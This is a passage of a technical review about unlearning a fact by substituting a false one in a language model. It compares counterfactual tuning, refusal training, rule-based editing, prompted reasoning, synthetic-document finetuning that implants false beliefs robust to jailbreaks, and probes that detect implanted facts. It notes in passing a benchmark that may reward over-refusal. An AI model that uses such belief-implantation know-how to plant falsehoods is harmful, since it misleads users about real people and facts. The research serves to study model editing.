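A developer could change only the birthplace, or everything that the new birthplace strictly entails, or everything that makes the old birthplace likely. The table shows what the model would output about Ilves under each rule.

| Question | Change only the target fact | Change what Porto strictly entails | Change what makes Tallinn likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was she born? | Porto | Porto | Porto |
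| In which country was she born? | Estonia | Portugal | Portugal |
| What is her citizenship? | Estonian | Estonian | Portuguese, or no answer |
| Where was her twin born? | Tallinn | Porto (or he isn't her twin) | Porto |
| Where did her mother work that year? | Tallinn | Tallinn | Porto |

Changing only the target fact is the smallest edit and adds a single falsehood to the model, but it fails almost immediately because the answer "Estonia" leaks the original fact. Training on the target alone can also strengthen the facts around it. When Wang and colleagues, who built the minimum-cut method DUMIC, unlearned 100 Harry Potter facts from Qwen3.5-27B using a small add-on, three of their five suppression methods left the model more confident in the supporting facts, on average, than before. The minimum cut raised the score for broken paths with all five methods, though with gradient ascent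 the model's score on reasoning tasks dropped from 0.90 to 0.62.

Changing only the facts that strictly follow from a birth in Porto deals with the chained questions that start from her birthplace, but which facts change depends on which rules count as strict. The rule that a person born in a city was born in that city's country needs a date, because someone born in Tallinn in 1980 was born in the Soviet Union. The rule that twins are born in the same place has rare exceptions, so a developer who treats it as merely likely can leave her twin brother's birthplace as Tallinn without any formal contradiction. This stopping rule also leaves the mother's job, the school and the surname unchanged, and all of them still point to Tallinn.

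Wang and colleagues note that fact editing follows a changed fact forward to its effects, while deep unlearning traces a fact backward to whatever supports it. Substitution needs both, because Portugal follows from the birthplace, the mother's job supports it, and the twin's birthplace is partly an effect and partly a support.

Changing every fact that makes Tallinn a likely answer best keeps the old fact from resurfacing, but it also damages the most neighbouring knowledge. When Wang and colleagues removed every supporting fact they had found, Gemma lost far more neighbouring answers than it did with the minimum cut, which left more paths to the old fact intact.

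Those experiments only removed facts. A developer using substitution would have to invent a new value for each one, and each new value has its own consequences. If the mother worked in Porto that year, she needs an employer there, and the brother needs a different first school. There is also no agreed way to decide what counts as likely. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. This should change how probable it is that the animal is venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues add that a rational agent doesn't spend all its time making its beliefs coherent, because it has other things to do. A developer with thousands of removal requests also has limited time.

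Choi and colleagues also left this question open, noting that people may disagree about how many hops a model should forget, or whether it should forget some chains at all. When a developer substitutes a new fact, it seems they should at least change everything that fact strictly entails. If a model says that Ilves was born in Porto and that Porto is in Portugal, but still places his birth in Estonia, it has visibly been altered. For clues that the new fact doesn't strictly rule out, adding a story that explains them seems easier than replacing them.

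### Training texts that contradict each other

Even without considering its consequences, a replacement can be incoherent because the invented training texts may contradict each other, as with Stephen King's two false birthplaces. Ye and colleagues call this *knowledge conflict*. It is explicit when two texts give incompatible values for the same fact, and implicit when texts conflict only given some background constraint. For example, one text might say that a woman was born in Porto, another that she was born in her grandmother's lifelong home, and a third that this home is in Riga.

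To measure conflict, they looked at how each text would change the model. The gradient of a text is the direction in which training on it would push the parameters. For two texts with gradients $g$ and $g'$, they computed the cosine similarity

$$\cos(g, g') = \frac{g\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}$$

which is 1 if both push the same way, 0 if the pushes are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They trained the model for 100 steps before measuring, because the add-on starts out at zero and gives meaningless gradients. Among true texts about a person, fewer than 10% of pairs had a negative similarity. Among texts invented independently, nearly half did.

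They then used a language model to write consistent texts. The model extracted facts such as birth date, birthplace, education and family from a person's biography and replaced them with false values that had to fit together. For example, if the birthplace was Beijing, the country had to be China. The model then wrote 500 passages from this false profile. A program checked each passage against the profile, and any that failed were rewritten. The average similarity rose to 0.694, with almost no negative pairs.

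This matters for training because opposing pushes cancel out. If $N$ gradients have equal length and an average pairwise similarity of $c$, their average is shorter than a single gradient by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}}$$

With Ye and colleagues' batches of 16 texts, the factor is 0.25 when $c$ is 0 and 0.84 when $c$ is 0.694, so consistent texts give a much clearer signal. But they also conflict less than true texts do, and true texts about one person shouldn't contradict each other much. Something other than consistency must be raising the similarity, probably because all 500 passages repeat the same short profile.

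Ye and colleagues mixed the two kinds of text in different proportions and trained Llama-3-8B on each mixture. The table shows accuracy on facts the model should forget (the forget set), facts it should keep (the retain set), and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.923 on the forget set and 0.921 on the retain set. The retain cost, calculated here from these scores, is the accuracy lost on the retain set divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set, so lower is better.

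| Consistent texts | Forget set | Retain set | Retain cost | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 | 0.476 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 | 0.441 |

With fully consistent texts, the forget score fell from 0.488 to 0.376, but with 90% consistent texts it was still 0.509. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting texts spoils the result. Accuracy on the retain set was almost the same at both ends of the table, which they describe as forgetting more without extra damage. But retain accuracy was still far below the original 0.921, and the TriviaQA score fell by 3.4 points.

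The sudden drop between 90% and 100% is odd. Cancelling gradients should produce a gradual improvement, since a mixture with 90% consistent texts already has most of the clearer signal. Damage to retained knowledge does shrink gradually from 50% onwards, and by that measure the model had made most of its progress by 90%. All the runs used the same random seed, so repeating them with different seeds would show whether the drop is real.

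Training settings may matter more than consistency. Plain substitution on independently invented texts had a retain cost of 1.30 in the main comparison by Ye and colleagues but 0.80 in this experiment, presumably because the settings differed. Making the texts consistent lowered it further, to 0.65.

None of these tests included questions about downstream consequences. A consistent profile that lists both Porto and Portugal would teach the model the two answers separately, so a correct "Portugal" wouldn't show that the model had inferred the country from the city. Teaching the answers this way may be good enough for a developer, but it only covers consequences someone thought to put in the profile. Ye and colleagues say enforcing consistency across open-ended text, with its chains of facts and causes, remains a major challenge.

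### What invented answers cost elsewhere

Ye and colleagues also suspected that training a model to state falsehoods about one person makes it more likely to invent things about other subjects, an effect they call *hallucination spillover*. They tested this with HaluEval, a benchmark of ordinary questions with answers that people have labelled as accurate or invented. A higher score means fewer hallucinations. The table compares seven methods, each applied to famous people from the RWKU benchmark.

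| Method | Forget set (Llama) | Retain set (Llama) | Retain cost (Llama) | HaluEval (Llama) | HaluEval (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal training | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO, preferring refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.918 | 0.715 |
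| DPO, preferring invented text | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.382 | 0.706 |
| Alternate preference optimisation | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.454 | 0.566 |

On Llama, plain counterfactual tuning, which is substitution alone, lowered the HaluEval score from 0.708 to 0.382, while gradient ascent lowered it to 0.657. Counterfactual tuning also produced the least forgetting. The other two methods that use invented answers did nearly as badly on HaluEval.

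The effect is less uniform on Mistral, where plain counterfactual tuning scored 0.706, about the same as DPO with refusals. The rise in Llama's score after refusal training is probably misleading too. Ye and colleagues suspect that the benchmark gives higher scores to models that refuse too much.

It's also hard to tell a new habit of inventing things from ordinary loss of knowledge. Ye and colleagues' formal definition of spillover counts any increase in wrong answers on unrelated questions, and a damaged model also gives more wrong answers. The three methods with the largest drops on Llama also have the lowest accuracy on the retain set. Ye and colleagues didn't report HaluEval scores for the model trained on consistent texts, so it's unclear whether removing the contradictions would help. There is no obvious reason it should, since the consistent texts are also false.

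The main burden of counterfactual tuning is writing and checking the invented passages, which the other approaches don't need. Computing time is a smaller burden. Plain counterfactual tuning took about 10 minutes per person on their hardware, compared with 8 for gradient ascent and 2 for refusal training.

### Refusal needs no invented world

Unlearning requires only that the old fact be unrecoverable, not that the model describe a coherent alternative world. Much of the work described above is therefore needed only because the old fact is replaced with a new one. An answer such as "I am unable to verify this information" doesn't contradict anything the model says about Porto, Portugal or twins.

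Inventing answers about real people is also risky. When Peleg and colleagues asked several unlearned models about a famous singer's public crisis, two suppressed models wrongly answered with sexual scandals. Peleg and colleagues call such uncontrolled outputs ethically and legally unacceptable, which is one reason their own method makes the model refuse. Substitution lets the developer choose the falsehood, and "Porto" is harmless, but it is still a false statement about a living person.

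Refusal also needs a stopping rule. A model that declines to name Ilves's birthplace can still say that she was born in Estonia and that her twin was born in Tallinn. Belief revision theory would allow this, because contraction gives up as little as possible, and "born in Estonia" doesn't imply "born in Tallinn". Revision is stricter, since anyone who accepts Porto has to give up Estonia. In a perfectly coherent model, substitution would therefore remove the forward consequences automatically, while refusal wouldn't. Current models aren't coherent enough for this to be an advantage in practice, and a developer can also train a model to refuse the question about her country. The checking system that Choi and colleagues built similarly declines a whole chain when any part of it looks forgotten.

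Refusal's main weakness is that it spreads to questions the model should still answer. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, refusal training cut accuracy on the retain set from 0.921 to 0.741, mostly on questions in the same question-and-answer form as the training data. Peleg and colleagues found a more severe case when they trained on narrow data. Llama-3.2-3B originally answered 44% of the questions about other facts closely tied to the Challenger disaster, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. After training with their refusal method, JensUn++, it answered none of them. For Ilves, the equivalent questions would be about her books.

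Better training data repaired most of the overall damage. Peleg and colleagues' full set includes questions about nearby facts that the model should keep. After JensUn++ with this set, accuracy across all the retained questions was 50.5%, compared with 51.1% originally, and there were no leaks. The developer still has to mark the boundary between what to remove and what to keep by hand, but the examples of what to keep are true facts that already exist. Substitution also needs a boundary, plus a set of falsehoods that agree with each other and with everything the model keeps.

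Refusal works less well when the model is continuing a text than when it is answering a question. Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model that could finish a story about a boy at a boarding school without drawing on Harry Potter, and a refusal halfway through a sentence would be useless for that. An invented school in a work of fiction also misinforms nobody, so contradictions between the replacements matter much less than they would if the replaced fact were a real novelist's birthplace.

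## Which methods carry a replacement to its consequences?

For the replacement of Mara Ilves's birthplace to succeed, the model has to answer "Portugal" when a user asks for her country of birth. Checking each answer, as MUNCH does, or removing the supporting facts may stop the model from answering "Estonia", but neither supplies "Portugal". Researchers have tried to supply the new answer by deriving consequences with rules, putting worked reasoning in the prompt, training on documents written as if the replacement were true, and teaching models to carry new facts through to their consequences.

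### Deriving the consequences with rules

A database can fill in a person's mother by looking up their father's wife. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, borrow this idea for fact editing. Their method works in five steps:

1. For each relation, take 10,000 examples from Wikidata and look for other paths that often connect the same two entities. This produced 3,120 candidate rules.
2. Put each rule into plain English and ask the model whether it is true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain. Keep the rules in the top two groups, about 180 in all.
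3. When an edit comes in, find the rules that its relation triggers.
4. Ask the model for the intermediate fact that each rule needs.
5. Edit the original fact and the derived facts together.

In one example, an edit changes Alice's father to Carol. A rule states that a person's mother is their father's spouse, so the system prompts the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is". The model outputs "Mary", and the editor records Carol as Alice's father and Mary as her mother. Without the second edit, the model would still give Rose, the previous answer, as Alice's mother.

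The table shows accuracy on RippleEdits for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, before and after adding ChainEdit. "Chains" combines the two compositionality tests.

| Editor | Logical generalisation | Chains | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 → 58.7 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 99.8 → 90.0 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 → 61.5 | 33.2 → 39.5 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| Fine-tuned add-on (LoRA) | 23.7 → 65.7 | 41.7 → 51.0 | 100.0 → 99.9 |

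MEMIT got worse at the direct question because it handles several simultaneous edits to one subject badly, a problem MEMIT-Merge is designed to fix. Dong and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning, the editor closest to plain substitution. Fine-tuning's starting scores on Llama are within 0.3 points of MEMIT-Merge's on all six measures, which looks like a copying error. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding ChainEdit to fine-tuning raised the score for logical generalisation from 16.5% to 55.6% but left the score for chains about the same (43.5% and 43.9%).

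The large gain in logical generalisation isn't evidence that the model deduces anything. The editor installs "Mary" as Alice's mother before the model is tested on that question, so the model only has to recall the answer. A user wouldn't notice the difference between recall and deduction, but it explains why the chain scores moved so little.

In another test, they put the intermediate fact in the prompt. MEMIT-Merge without ChainEdit then rose from 33.2% to 68.4% on chains, but only from 19.3% to 33.1% on logical generalisation. Many chains therefore seem to fail because the model doesn't retrieve the intermediate fact. On the logical questions, the model usually fails to apply the rule even when the fact is in the prompt.

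If no rule covers a consequence, ChainEdit derives nothing and the model has only the original edit. For Ilves, a rule that links a birthplace to its country would produce "Portugal". But Wikidata is unlikely to yield a rule about which registry holds a birth record, so the underlying editor would have to handle that question, and it scored about 20% on logical questions on its own. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their source can't capture every logical relationship, and that keeping only generally valid rules loses those that hold under particular conditions.

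A rule can also change more than it should. One of Dong and colleagues' examples derives nationality from place of birth, which would make Ilves a Portuguese citizen even though being born in Porto doesn't guarantee citizenship. Other rules permit two incompatible updates. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either Alice's father must be changed to Carol's or Carol's to Alice's. ChainEdit stores both options and leaves the choice to a user or another system, so it doesn't resolve the problem of Ilves's twin. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as rules are added.

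### Worked reasoning in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues' RippleCoT adds examples of reasoning to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Each example contains a new fact, a question that depends on it, the steps that connect them, and the answer. One example starts from the false fact that the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia, asks who her head of state is, and reasons from Croatia to the answer, Zoran Milanović. The prompt normally includes five examples, chosen because their questions resemble the user's. After the examples, a prompt about Ilves would state that she was born in Porto and ask for her country of birth.

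On MQuAKE's chains, adding these examples to the prompt raised GPT-J's accuracy from 67.2% with plain in-context editing to 81.7%, and Vicuna-7B's from 20.6% to 87.3%. Adding "Think step by step" to the plain prompt didn't help either model (59.3% and 20.0%), so the gain came from the examples. On RippleEdits, Vicuna scored 89.8%, but GPT-J reached only 47.5%, slightly below ROME and MEMIT. The MQuAKE scores are probably inflated, because by default Zhao and colleagues took the examples from MQuAKE itself, so a model could learn the benchmark's style of question and answer from the prompt as well as how to reason from a new fact.

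RippleCoT also works with many edits. It keeps the new facts in a list and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. With RippleCoT, GPT-J's accuracy was almost the same with 3,000 edited items (79.9%) as with one (80.1%), while with MEMIT it fell from 12.3% to 1.8%.

Like plain in-context editing, RippleCoT leaves the old fact in the parameters, so the model answers "Tallinn" again when the prompt lacks the added text. If the retrieval step misses the entry for Ilves, perhaps because the question names only *The Salt Road*, nothing in the prompt leads the model to answer "Porto". RippleCoT could be useful for a company that controls every prompt, but it would hide the birthplace rather than unlearn it.

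### Documents that take the replacement for granted

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, an Anthropic report, describe a method that does change the parameters. The developer first writes a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then generates types of document that might mention the fact, plans individual documents, writes them and revises them. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were ordinary web text.

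For Ilves, the universe context could be the story about her mother's visit to Porto. The documents could include a newspaper profile, a festival programme and a Portuguese library's notes on local authors. Many would mention Porto in passing.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believe the false facts. It defines "belief" by behaviour and internal activations, which avoids the question of whether a model believes things as a person does. The experiments mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, with 24 false facts, and compared training on synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and the best of 20 persuasive prompts. An AI judge decided whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

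The first group of tests covers distant reasoning. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. None of these questions included the fact. Models trained on synthetic documents generally used the false temperature, as did models given it in the prompt. AlphaEdit did poorly. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of October 2025*, a LessWrong round-up, reports rates of nearly 100% for synthetic documents and about 25% for editing on practical tasks with plausible facts.

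AlphaEdit's poor result may come partly from a mismatch between the method and the task. It replaces one short object with another, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each multi-paragraph story into single sentences to use it. Replacing "Tallinn" with "Porto" would suit it better, though its results on RippleEdits suggest that it would still have trouble with the consequences of the change.

To test robustness, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked models to find the error in a passage based on the false fact, and had a second AI argue against it over four turns. Models given the false fact only in a prompt often went back to the true one. Those trained on documents mostly kept the false fact, and sometimes argued for it by citing details from the invented story. Qwen3-32B, trained on six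 false facts, kept to them at about the same rate whether it reasoned briefly or for up to 1,200 tokens.

The remaining tests examine the model's internals. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one on general knowledge to distinguish true statements from false ones, and it mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. It did the same for facts given in a prompt. If the prompted model still represents those facts as false, the test can't be very strict.

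A harder test used probes trained on other implanted facts to find implanted falsehoods. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the false events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. A detectable fact isn't necessarily one that the model rejects, because a probe might be picking up some quirk of the invented documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text did.

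### Which false facts fail to hold

Facts that contradict basic knowledge don't hold well. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the cube in a physics problem, but it chose the correct law when shown descriptions of both and asked which was more likely. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on this claim could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. In general, the more implausible a fact was, the more often models rejected it when they saw both versions.

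The original model's probabilities predict fairly well which facts will hold. Slocum and colleagues measured how likely the unmodified model was to choose the false multiple-choice option, and this explained about 60% of the variation in most of their tests. Asking the model to rate the fact's plausibility worked less well.

By this standard, an obscure novelist's birthplace should be easy to replace, because being born in Porto instead contradicts no law of nature and the real birthplace appears in few training texts. A famous person's birthplace would be harder to replace, because it appears in many more of them.

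### Why variety matters

The most useful experiment on why replacements stay local is in an appendix to *Believe It or Not*. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. In the least varied set, all the texts were paraphrases of the universe context. More variety had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved scores on tests of distant reasoning. This fits the idea that a replacement reaches only the contexts its training covers. Here the model did have an older, true fact to override.

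Making the documents agree with the universe context and state the fact clearly helped a lot, in line with what Ye and colleagues found about consistent replacement texts. Making them more realistic helped much less. Whether the claims were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference.

Synthetic documents are expensive compared with fine-tuning on one question and a few rewordings. At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues paid about 80 dollars per fact to generate them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimate 16 dollars with a cheaper model. Models usually adopt the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so inserting a plausible birthplace might cost less. The developer would still have to choose the details about Ilves's brother and check that the documents match them.

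Without precautions, a trained model mentioned the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text and starting each invented document with a marker that the training loss ignored reduced this side effect. If a model mentioned Ilves's birthplace in unrelated conversations, it would draw attention to the subject she wanted left alone.

### Training a model to spread new facts

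Writing thousands of documents for every fact would be unnecessary if a model could learn, once, how to spread any new fact. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, attempt this by changing what MEND's second network learns to do. In MEND, this network takes the gradient of a new fact and modifies it before the update. It is trained so that the edited model can answer paraphrases of the original question. PropMEND trains it on questions about consequences:

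$$\tilde W = W - g_\phi\big(\nabla_W[-\log p_W(f)]\big)$$

$$\min_\phi\; -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i\mid q_i)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_W\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}\big)$$

Here $f$ is a sentence stating the new fact, $W$ and $\tilde W$ are the model's parameters before and after the edit, and $g_\phi$ is the second network. The questions $q_i$, with answers $a_i$, depend on the fact. The KL term penalises changes in the model's predictions on unrelated questions, and $c$ balances this penalty against answering the $q_i$ correctly. After training, the developer needs only the sentence "Mara Ilves was born in Porto". The network should then turn that sentence's gradient into an update that also makes the model produce "Portugal".

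Liu and colleagues found that 31.9% of the propagation questions in their RippleEdits test set have an answer that appears word for word in the edit. A model can answer these by repeating what it has just learned. On the questions whose answers don't appear in the edit, the unedited Llama-3.2-1B scored 9.2%, MEMIT 12.7% and PropMEND 22.4%. Adding the fact to the prompt also scored 22.4%, so much of the remaining failure may come from the small model not knowing the related facts. Continued training of the whole model on the new sentence scored 76.0% on the word-for-word questions but only 7.8% on the others, which shows that the change stayed local.

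They then built a cleaner test about well-known countries, people and organisations. It introduces an invented person, such as Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States and later moved to South Korea, and asks for the currency of the country where he was born. The table shows accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in per cent. "Unseen" means that the entities or relations in the questions didn't appear in the second network's training.

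| Method | Familiar entities and relations | Unseen entities | Unseen relations | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |

PropMEND matches the prompt on familiar material, but its accuracy drops quickly as the material becomes less familiar. Giving it a network about 20 times larger and more than seven times as many training examples raised accuracy in the first column to 98.5%, but in the last to only 17.8%. This suggests that the network learns to spread facts along particular relations rather than learning a general skill. In a smaller version of PropMEND, replacing the consequence questions with paraphrases during training cut accuracy on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. As with synthetic documents, the model mostly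 handles the kinds of use it was trained on.

PropMEND would probably get Ilves's country of birth right, because that is a common relation, but fail on her birth registry. Liu and colleagues tested it only with one edit at a time and short answers, and found in preliminary work that longer answers got worse. PropMEND's second network was also as large as the model being edited.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to act on any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 invented facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tags, and then tested it on new facts. An answer counted only if the model used the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers counted, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts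 and 86% after training on 10,000.

The low starting point is a little misleading, because the original model often used the fact but attributed it to the prompt. Such answers would also be a problem for an unlearning developer, since a user who reads "according to the provided facts, she was born in Porto" can tell that somebody planted the answer.

On questions about causes and rough estimates, the trained model used most kinds of false fact almost as often as models trained on documents about that one fact, but it gave in more easily when a user pushed back. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tags improved the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger note that it also optimised the model against their main measure, which makes the measure harder to trust. The tags share RippleCoT's drawback that removing the fact from the prompt brings back "Tallinn", because part of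 the training teaches the model to behave normally when the tags are empty.

The prompt-based model has one advantage over models trained on documents about a single false fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. The document-trained models had lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the prompt-based model had kept most of it. The document-trained models' scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a check of general ability would have missed this damage.

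### New answer, old answer or neither

Like studies of fact editing in general, most of these studies don't report how often a model that fails to give the new answer gives the old one instead.

| Method | New answer to consequence questions | Other answers | Test of whether the old fact is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainEdit | 59–66% on logical questions, 37–51% on chains (Llama) | Old and neither counted together | None |
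| RippleCoT | 82–87% on MQuAKE's altered chains | Old and neither counted together | None, and the parameters are unchanged |
| PropMEND | 64% on familiar relations, 18% when all is unseen | Wrong answers counted together | None, and the main test uses invented people with no old fact |
| Synthetic documents | High for plausible facts | Mostly the old answer, since the judge skips unclear ones | Challenges, debate and jailbreaks |
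| Facts in prompt tags | Close to synthetic documents on most indirect questions | Old answers and answers that cite the prompt | Challenges only, and the old fact returns without the tag |

Cohen and colleagues found the old answer in about 20% to 27% of ROME's failures. If the share is similar for MEMIT, the old answer would come back on about one logical question in five without ChainEdit and one in ten with it. This is a rough estimate because it applies a figure from ROME and older models to MEMIT.

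The evaluation of synthetic document training comes closest to a direct test of leaks. Its judge compares the true and the false fact, so a low score means that the old answer has returned. However, Slocum and colleagues drop unclear answers, so the score covers only answers that clearly favour one fact. If 10% of those favour the old fact and the model declines to answer half the questions, the old fact would appear in 5% of all replies. For recent events, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%.

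The judge can also miss a leak. One of Qwen's reasoning traces about cakes included 350°F as the common advice before settling on 450°F. That counts as a success for the implanted belief, but the equivalent for Ilves would be "some sources give Tallinn, but she was born in Porto", which reveals the fact she wanted removed. Slocum and colleagues say they measured how deep and general the implanted beliefs are, not how well the old facts resist extraction. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of the Anthropic report, argues that measurement is the main difficulty in this research because models have a loose collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief to check.

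Wang and colleagues did test the method as unlearning. They fine-tuned models on incorrect information about hazardous topics and report that the models almost always gave it instead of what they knew before, even under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. This is the best evidence that a replacement can keep the old answer from coming back. But a jailbreak is usually a different way of asking for the same information, whereas a question about Ilves's birth registry is about another fact that depends on it.
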